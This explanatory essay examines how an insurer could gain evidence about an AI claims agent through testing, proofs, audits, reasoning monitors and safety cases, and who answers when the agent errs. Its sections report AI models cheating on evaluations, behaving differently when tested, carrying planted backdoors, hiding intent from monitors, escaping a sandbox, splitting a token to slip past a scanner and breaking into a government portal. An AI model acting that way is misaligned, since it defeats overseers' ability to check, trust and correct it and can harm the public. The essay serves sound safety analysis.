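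But the average human may be too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues point out that their human figures include people who were drunk, distracted or aggressive, and that a lower crash rate than theirs doesn't by itself make a car "safe". A sober, attentive driver is also a legitimate comparison and would be a harder test. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) adds that crash counts don't include robotaxis' other harms, such as parking in bike lanes, blocking emergency vehicles and adding to traffic by driving around empty. It favours a comparison with buses and trains instead. Similarly, if the insurer could train its assessors to make half as many errors, their present 5 per cent error rate would be a weak target for the agent.

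Even if the insurer sets the same target for a human assessor and an AI agent, it will need more evidence about the agent. Nobody tests whether a new assessor can tell a flooded kitchen from a swimming pool, because practically every adult can, and people who know her would have noticed if she couldn't. The agent's skills don't go together the way a person's do, so a good score on burst pipes is weaker evidence about its other work. The insurer also has much more to lose by not testing the agent, since one undetected fault could affect every customer with a similar claim.

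## What testing, inspection and proof can show

An insurer that wants more evidence about its AI claims agent will probably start by testing it on claims whose right answers it knows. It can also ask engineers to prove properties of the software, look for clues inside the model, or read the reasoning the model writes as it works. These methods provide different evidence, and some of what people most want to know about an agent can't be learned from any of them.

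### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a supplier offers the insurer an improved agent and promises that it wrongly refuses fewer than one claim in 10,000. The insurer audits 1,000 of its decisions and finds no wrongful refusals. That is encouraging, but an agent that wrongly refused one claim in 1,000, ten times the promised limit, would have a 37 per cent chance of producing the same result.

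If the agent fails with probability p on each claim, and the claims are independent, its chance of getting through n claims without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians often set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is called the 95 per cent upper bound, and an agent with a failure rate above it would produce a failure-free run that long less than one time in twenty.

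So after 1,000 clean claims, the insurer can say only that the agent probably fails on fewer than 3 in 1,000. To support the supplier's promise, the insurer needs about 30,000 clean claims, which would cost £600,000 at £20 a check. To show a rate below one in a million, it would need 3 million clean claims, which is thirty years of its claims.

Even an agent that does better than promised may not pass. If it wrongly refused one claim in 20,000, half the promised error rate, it would have a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 claims without a failure. To allow for a single failure, the insurer would have to plan a sample of about 47,000 claims.

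Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems* (1993) how badly this limits tests of software that people's lives depend on. The target for critical flight software was less than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They also calculated that if engineers have no other grounds for confidence, a program that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. By that reasoning, an agent that has handled 30,000 claims without failing is about as likely as not to fail at least once in the next 30,000.

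Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock did a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to do that. Waymo had driven nearly 275 million miles by June 2026, but it had changed its cars' software along the way, and the calculation assumes that the driver stays the same.

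### Where the sum goes wrong

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, and insurance claims often aren't. If the insurer's 30,000 audited claims came from 300 hailstorms, with 100 similar claims from each, an agent that treated all the claims from a storm alike would have faced only 300 independent tests. The bound would then be 1 per cent, a hundred times weaker than it looked.

The bound also holds only if future claims resemble the audited ones. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 audited claims concerned floods. The bound for floods alone is again 1 per cent, so if a wet winter brought 20,000 flood claims, the agent could wrongly refuse 200 families without contradicting its clean record.

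Strictly, the count of clean cases goes back to zero after a software update. The insurer may reasonably believe that a small update leaves most decisions unchanged, but it is then relying on its judgement of the update as well as on the count. This reasoning also assumes that the auditors are right. If they notice only half of the wrongful refusals, the insurer needs twice as many clean cases.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. Staff told it to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions to submit results to the website GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then submitted its results to GitHub.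 The company's existing tests had missed this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do.

### Aims that tests can't tell apart

New tests based on past failures will catch more failures of the same kind, but adding cases can't settle what an agent's aims are. Many different aims fit any set of decisions, just as many different curves pass through any set of points on a graph. The two imaginary agents, for example, made different decisions only after a river flooded. The sampling bound limits how often an agent can go wrong on claims like those in the sample, but it doesn't cover what the agent will do in a situation that never came up.

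In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. A tester could have run a million 2023 prompts and found nothing wrong. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour, and training against examples of it taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to behave this way, their work shows that such behaviour can survive standard safety training, but not how often it would arise by accident.

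Evaluation awareness makes things worse because the test itself can act as the trigger. An agent might wrongly refuse one claim in 100, but only when it thinks nobody is checking. If it recognised 99 per cent of the insurer's test claims as tests, its error rate in the audit would be one in 10,000. The insurer would then expect ten wrongful refusals a year, but its real customers would suffer about 1,000.

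The insurer can defend itself fairly well against this particular agent by letting it decide real claims and afterwards choosing at random which ones to audit, so the agent can't tell which ones will be checked. But errors then reach customers before anyone finds them. The insurer also can't wait for a major flood, or for the agent to come across a manager's password, to learn how it behaves. It has to stage such events, and an agent might recognise that they are staged.

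Researchers have begun to measure how far staged tests mislead. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. It looked at long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models behaved worse in the tests, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were improving their behavior for the tests.

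The models' beliefs about what the tests were for may explain this. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct or an incorrect purpose shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also showed the largest gaps. If the insurer staged a flood to see whether its agent treated people fairly, and the agent thought it was a test of speed, the agent might refuse claims that it would have investigated properly in a real flood.

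Test scores can't be assumed to understate how well a model will behave in use. The study is about how models interpret a confusing situation, and a model with something to hide might behave better in tests than in use. The insurer therefore can't correct a test score by subtracting a fixed amount for good behaviour, because it doesn't know whether to add or subtract.

### When the agent cheats

An agent may also pass a test without doing the work. METR (2026) set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR counts any attempt to exploit a bug in the test or use a forbidden strategy as cheating. On one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed tests it wasn't supposed to see. On another, it extracted hidden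 source code that spelled out the expected answer.

METR's estimate of the horizon then depended almost entirely on what it did with those attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what METR's tasks can measure |

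Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied mainly on OpenAI's other test results and the long-run trend to judge that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models.

The insurer could meet the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose its agent takes an exam of 1,000 old claims. It gets 800 right by honest work and 50 wrong, and for the remaining 150 it copies the auditors' answers from a shared folder. It scores 80 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 95 per cent if it counts as success. Leaving out the 150 gives 94 per cent, but this makes the exam easier if the agent looked up the answers to the hardest claims. METR lost its data on several informative long tasks in this way. The insurer would have learned that the agent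 sometimes copies answers when it has access to them, but none of the three scores measures how it would have done on those 150 claims without help. To find out, the insurer would have to lock the folder and run them again.

METR found some comfort in how openly Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch this much, OpenAI would probably catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. A model that had truly improved would look the same, and METR thinks that telling the two apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which outside testers don't normally get before a release. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review METR's post, although METR says the review didn't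 change its conclusions.

### What a proof proves

A mathematical proof can cover every case, which no number of tests can do. Engineers begin with a specification, an exact statement of what the program must always or never do. They then describe the program in mathematical terms and prove that it meets the specification for every possible input, with software checking each step of the proof. For the insurer's payment software, the specification might be that no payment ever exceeds the recorded policy limit.

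Such a proof also holds whatever the agent's aims are, because the payment software blocks the payment regardless of why the agent asked for it. Someone who worries that tests can't reveal an agent's aims therefore has good reason to value proofs about the barriers around it.

But the theorem is about a description of the program and its surroundings. It assumes that staff recorded the limit correctly, that every payment passes through this software, and that the hardware works. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three formally verified systems that each run across several computers. Some could crash servers or return wrong results. The bugs arose where the real system broke an assumption that the verified parts relied on. They found no faults in the protocols that the proofs covered.

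Proof also takes a lot of work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying seL4, an operating system core with roughly 8,700 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. Neural networks are even harder to verify because nobody wrote their rules down. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons. A language model has billions of numerical settings. Even with unlimited computing power, the insurer would struggle to write a specification for "recognises a burst pipe in a photograph", because it has no exact definition of all such photographs.

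In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose extending proof to AI that acts in the world, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee could be a probability, such as a chance of some harm below one in a million.

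The proof's value then depends on how accurate the world model is. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols rather than the world itself, and that nobody is close to modelling biology or human behaviour in enough detail to rule out the harms people fear most from AI. To prove that a refusal would do no serious harm, the insurer would need a model of what a family does in the weeks after its kitchen floods, including whether it has savings or relatives nearby.

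A defender can answer that a world model may be crude as long as it is cautious. The engineers could assume that any photograph might mislead the agent and any customer might be destitute, and then prove that no refusal takes effect until a person has signed it. This guarantee is probably feasible, but it covers only procedure and can't show that the person was right to sign. The more cautious the world model becomes, the more of the work goes back to people.

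### Searching for a hidden goal

If proof works best on the barriers around an agent, the insurer still needs another way to learn about the agent itself. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring. Adversarial auditors actively search for bad behaviour and may examine the model's activations as well as its answers.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this on the sleeper agents in 2024. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, using general questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. They gave it no examples of the misbehaviour. When the classifier scored one prompt that would set off the bad behaviour and one that wouldn't, it scored the first higher more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers cautioned that behaviour they had planted might show up inside the model much more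 clearly than a goal that developed naturally.

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more realistic test, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to get high scores from reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, by exploiting the graders' supposed quirks. One supposed quirk was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to reveal what it was doing. They then gave the model to four teams who didn't know its goal and had three days to find it.

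Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing responses from the model, and used a tool that breaks its activations into thousands of features that people can label. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed.

An insurer that rents a model over the internet is in much the same position as the fourth team. It would need the supplier, or auditors given access by the supplier, to do the search. Four teams are too few to give a success rate, and unlike real auditors, they knew there was probably something to find. The training data also contained documents about the graders' quirks, while a goal that arose by accident might leave no such evidence.

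Those doubts matter most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose one agent in ten has a hidden goal, and an audit finds three out of four such goals and never raises a false alarm. A clean audit would cut the chance that this agent has a hidden goal from 10 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. If the audit found only one natural goal in ten, the chance would fall only to about 9.1 per cent. Planting goals lets researchers measure how often the audit finds planted goals, but not how often it finds natural ones.

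Developers can also make their own instruments unreliable. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting organised by the research group FAR.AI, mentions interpretations that assume the wrong structure inside a model and probes that a model learns to evade. If a developer trained the claims agent until a deception probe no longer detected anything, the agent might have become honest, or it might have learned to be dishonest in ways the probe can't detect. Developers would therefore do well to reserve some instruments for checking and never train against them.

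### Reading the reasoning

A monitor, usually another AI model, can read an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble. If the claims agent wrote that it would refuse a customer's claim because she seemed unlikely to appeal, the problem would be obvious. Even incomplete reasoning can be useful if it reveals the worst cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

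When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company calling the drop "substantial". According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers pushed it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI responded by adding monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers let Astra use tools.

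Astra broke fewer rules than Sol in most of OpenAI's own tests. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* rightly concludes that a safer model isn't necessarily easier to monitor, but the decline in monitorability also weakens the evidence that Astra is safer. As an invented example, suppose the insurer's agent refuses 15,000 claims a year, 500 of them wrongly, and a monitor that reads its reasoning flags 80 per cent of the wrongful refusals and 5 per cent of the others. Staff would check 1,125 flagged claims for £22,500, instead of all 15,000 for £300,000, and would find 400 of the 500 errors.

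Now suppose a new version makes just as many wrongful refusals but reveals less, so the monitor flags only 40 per cent of them. Staff would find 200 errors, and wrongful refusals would seem to have halved on the monthly chart. To find out what had happened, the insurer would have to audit a random sample of unflagged refusals, or test the monitor on refusals already known to be wrong.

Training may be one cause of unrevealing reasoning. If the graders that score a model's work can see its reasoning and mark it down for bad intentions, the model may learn to stop mentioning them. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model penalised for thoughts about cheating went on cheating but hid its intent. OpenAI later discovered that graders had accidentally been able to see the reasoning of some of its recent models during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating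 the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor. It also notes that Anthropic had made the same mistake.

A monitor can also watch what an agent does, which doesn't depend on the agent's candour, but it needs to check whole sequences of actions. The long-running model that OpenAI paused once tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked it for sending a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them later, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. Each step could look harmless on its own, though in this case the model openly wrote that it was getting round the scanner.

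OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. The company tested the new safeguards on a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. They caught considerably more misbehavior than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The result is promising, but the company was testing its own safeguards, and only on known problems.

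### Safety cases

The insurer would still have to decide whether the audits, the proofs, the search for hidden goals and the record of what its monitor caught together justify letting the agent work alone. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power set out such reasoning in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a report that argues step by step, from evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in particular conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) refers to a system that is "acceptably safe", so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable before the argument can begin.

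The insurer might write one for windscreen claims, where a mistake costs a few hundred pounds. Its main claim could be that the improved agent can settle these alone because its wrongful refusals will be rare and will be noticed soon. The insurer would break this down into supporting claims and attach evidence to each.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly refuses fewer than 1 in 1,000 windscreen claims | 3,000 real decisions, chosen at random after the agent made them, with no wrongful refusal | A sample full of claims from one hailstorm, a new version of the model, or auditors who miss errors |
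| It can't settle any other kind of claim | A proof about the software that releases decisions, and tests of how claims are labelled | A storm-damaged roof that someone has filed as a windscreen |
| It has no aim that would make it treat customers worse in unusual conditions | Staged emergencies, and a search for hidden goals by auditors with access to the model's insides | An aim that neither the staging nor the search brings out |
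| If it starts to refuse valid claims, staff will notice within a week and stop it | Planted wrongful refusals that the monitor caught, and a rehearsed shutdown | A new version whose reasoning reveals less |

Writing the argument out this way makes it easier to attack, which is much of its value. The claim about the agent's aims has the weakest evidence, so the insurer relies on monitoring in case that claim is false. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent has a harmful hidden aim and a 10 per cent chance that the monitoring fails. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.5 per cent. But an agent skilled enough to hide an aim from auditors might also hide it from the monitor, and then the chance of both is closer to 5 per cent.

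Safety cases can also miss serious dangers. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had treated the job as paperwork.

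In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that AI developers should have to produce similar structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

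The guidelines address several of the weaknesses described above. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they recommend hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders and tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. They also recommend keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions and using monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only training, so an insurer would still need its own case for using the finished model on claims. By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases but couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, and so depended heavily on containment.

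The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines, which also call for written dissents and approval by senior leaders. He doubts that following every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and worries about relying on a list of remaining risks. The Nimrod gives that worry some support, since a long, neat list can still omit the hazard that matters.

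A deeper difficulty is defining the system that a safety case covers. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that safety engineers first draw a boundary between the system and its environment, then state the conditions in which they claim the system is safe. He argues that anyone who tries this with a highly capable AI soon encounters unsolved scientific problems about agents. The boundary can be unclear even for the claims agent. If it can write instructions to other software, or persuade a tired assessor to approve its drafts, then parts of what the insurer called the environment have started to behave as parts of the system. A safety case is easier to make for a windscreen agent with few powers than for a general one, which is a reason to limit the agent's powers.

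Outsiders can test claims that a developer would like to be true. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four groups of assessors in November 2026. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The second and third claims depend on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without leaving any sign in its reasoning, finding no attempts would be much weaker evidence that there had been none.

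Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't have a finding removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

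## Who answers when an AI decides wrongly

Even an AI agent with a sound safety case will sometimes be wrong. If the insurer's agent wrongly rejects a family's claim for a flooded kitchen, the family needs someone to explain the decision, reverse it and cover the cost of the delay. They may also want someone to blame. They could start with the assessor if a human had made the mistake, but some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame when a machine makes it.

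### The responsibility gap

People have traditionally held a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that this stops being fair once machines learn. If the maker and operator can't predict, even in principle, how a machine will behave, they can't be morally responsible or liable for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

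Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and the commander never ordered the attack. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

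The family whose claim was refused could consider a similar list of people or systems to hold responsible. The developers never saw the claim, the claims manager didn't choose the outcome, and the agent, as Véliz would point out, has nothing to lose.

However, people can know that a system will make errors without being able to predict each one. If the claims agent has a 1 per cent error rate, the insurer knows that some families will be wrongly refused, though not which ones. A factory owner can't predict which worker will lose a finger in an unguarded machine, but he is still responsible for not fitting a guard. Matthias's argument is stronger when a system fails in a way that nobody had reason to expect.

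Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested another reply in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015). Someone of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine later does. An insurer's director could sign such an agreement for the claims agent. Her signature would settle who has to pay or resign, but it is less clear that it would make her blameworthy. A father who promises to pay for anything his son breaks owes the neighbour for a broken window, even though he didn't break it.

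Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that there is no gap, because responsibility takes several forms and people's practices of holding others responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asked the pessimists to explain when gaps arise and why they would matter. If an insurer replaced assessors who made 5,000 errors a year with an agent that made 3,000, some customers would have nobody to blame, but 2,000 more would get the right decision. That seems a good trade as long as the insurer still compensates the 3,000 customers who get the wrong one.

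Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, worry more about cases where many people share responsibility and each can blame the others. They argue that calling a system "autonomous" draws attention away from the people who chose its objectives and permissions. In their view, the refused family could hold many people responsible but would struggle to get any of them to act.

### What each party can do

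Blame, liability, explanation and repair have different requirements. Blame arguably requires a mind, since it makes little sense to resent something that can't act for reasons, although Semler would say the mind needn't be conscious. Liability requires somebody with money whom the law recognises, and companies qualify without having minds of their own. Explanation requires good records and someone who can interpret them. Repairing a wrong decision requires someone with the authority to change it. If there is a responsibility gap, it mainly concerns blame, and the family can have its kitchen repaired even if that gap remains.

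Suppose the agent mistook new water stains for old ones in a dark photograph and refused a £10,000 claim because it judged the leak to be gradual. A human reviewer approved the refusal after three minutes. The insurer's log shows which exclusion the agent applied and which photographs it opened. The reviewer can say what she noticed, and the developer can examine the model but may not find out why it misread the stains.

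The reviewer could have stopped the letter, but now only the insurer can reverse the decision. The insurer also owes the £10,000 under its policy, whoever made the mistake. The insurer can tell the agent to ask for a clearer photograph in future, but only the developer can retrain the model. So the family should only have to deal with the insurer, which can then seek help or money from the developer.

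The insurer may not recover much from the developer. Suppose a faulty update leads to 500 wrongful refusals, and each costs the insurer £2,000 in hotel bills and compensation on top of the claim, for a total of £1 million. If the developer's contract limits its liability to £200,000, the insurer bears the other £800,000. The insurer then has a stronger financial reason to prevent another error than the developer that made this one, so it should negotiate the limit before it switches the agent on.

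### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how simple liability can be when the loss is small. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

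Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It also held that Moffatt didn't need to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

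The tribunal asked only whether Air Canada had taken care, so the chatbot's lack of a mind made no difference. The tribunal didn't need to know how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada didn't explain it. Nor did the tribunal have to decide whether the chatbot understood what it was saying or whether its maker could have predicted the answer.

The case doesn't establish much law. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in a message to a legal discussion list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. It was also an easy case, since Moffatt had a screenshot and the airline had already admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. If an agent refuses a customer's claim for a plausible but false reason, the customer may have no such evidence.

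### The Medicare portal

The Australian government did not know for almost three months that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent tried the Medicare portal. It broke in early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

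OpenAI later told officials that the model had made the server carry out instructions without a password. It had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August while reviewing billions of old runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The message went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

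At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company's response had not been good enough, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

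That admission matters because people can't demand an explanation for something they don't know happened. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon says the company is trying to find a standard for its "voluntary actions". OpenAI itself decided when to report its agent's conduct and to whom. It has since added real-time monitoring, which Kwon said allowed it to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

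OpenAI seems unlikely to face a penalty for the Medicare breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Hacking offences would also be hard to apply, because they usually require a person who intended to gain access. OpenAI says it never intended the breach, and the agent isn't legally a person. In criminal law, this comes close to Matthias's responsibility gap.

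In November the Australian government announced plans to close this legal gap. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a proposed "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model caused harm that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors wouldn't need to show that anyone intended the harm.

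CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* said that companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation, which is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review sets no start date. Until parliament passes a law, whether a company reports the next such incident will also depend largely on its goodwill.

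### Human sign-off

Many organisations try to settle who is responsible by having a person approve the machine's decisions. Madeleine Clare Elish warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this person may be there mainly to take the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person, who had little control over what happened, absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

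In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that her phone had distracted her, so she wasn't merely a scapegoat. But they also criticised Uber for poor safety management and inadequate supervision of its drivers. Uber had designed a job that was hard to do, because it required drivers to keep watching a car that nearly always drove itself.

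Human reviewers can also make decisions worse. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to fall short when the task was making a decision. Results were more promising for creating things, such as text, though fewer experiments tested this.

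The results also depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73 per cent accurate and people alone were 55 per cent accurate. Together they were 69 per cent accurate, presumably because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and the AI alone 73 per cent, but together they scored 90 per cent. People who are good at a task may also be better at telling when the AI is wrong.

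A conscientious reviewer could make the claims agent's decisions less accurate. Of the agent's 15,000 refusals a year, 500 are wrong. Suppose the reviewer catches 300 of those but also overturns 5 per cent of the 14,500 correct refusals, which is 725. The number of wrong decisions then rises from 500 to 925. The insurer might still want the review because a family without a kitchen suffers more than an insurer that pays a claim it didn't owe, but it shouldn't expect greater accuracy.

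Other reviewers simply agree with the machine. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Even the most experienced group often followed wrong suggestions. They classified about 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell further, from about 80 per cent to about 20 per cent.

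Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes them useful. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. After the introduction, doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before. The study was observational, so other changes may explain the drop. Insurers still have reason to keep their reviewers in practice by having them decide some claims without AI.

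A person's approval of an AI's decision is a useful check if she has the evidence, time and authority to reject it. An insurer that uses AI to decide claims could test its reviewer by adding refusals it knows are wrong to her queue. If she approved most of them, her approval would mainly serve to identify someone to blame.

### What the law requires

Some rules about AI are enforceable, while others are only promises.

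| Rule or promise | Who must do what | Whether anyone can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Organisations that make significant decisions about people wholly by software must usually let them contest the decision and obtain human review | Yes. Regulators can impose fines, and individuals can seek compensation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers must manage risks, and organisations that use the systems must appoint competent overseers and keep logs | Yes, through fines, but these duties begin only in 2027 and 2028 |
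| EU revised product liability directive | Makers of defective products, including software, must compensate people for injury, damaged property or lost data | Yes, in national courts, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
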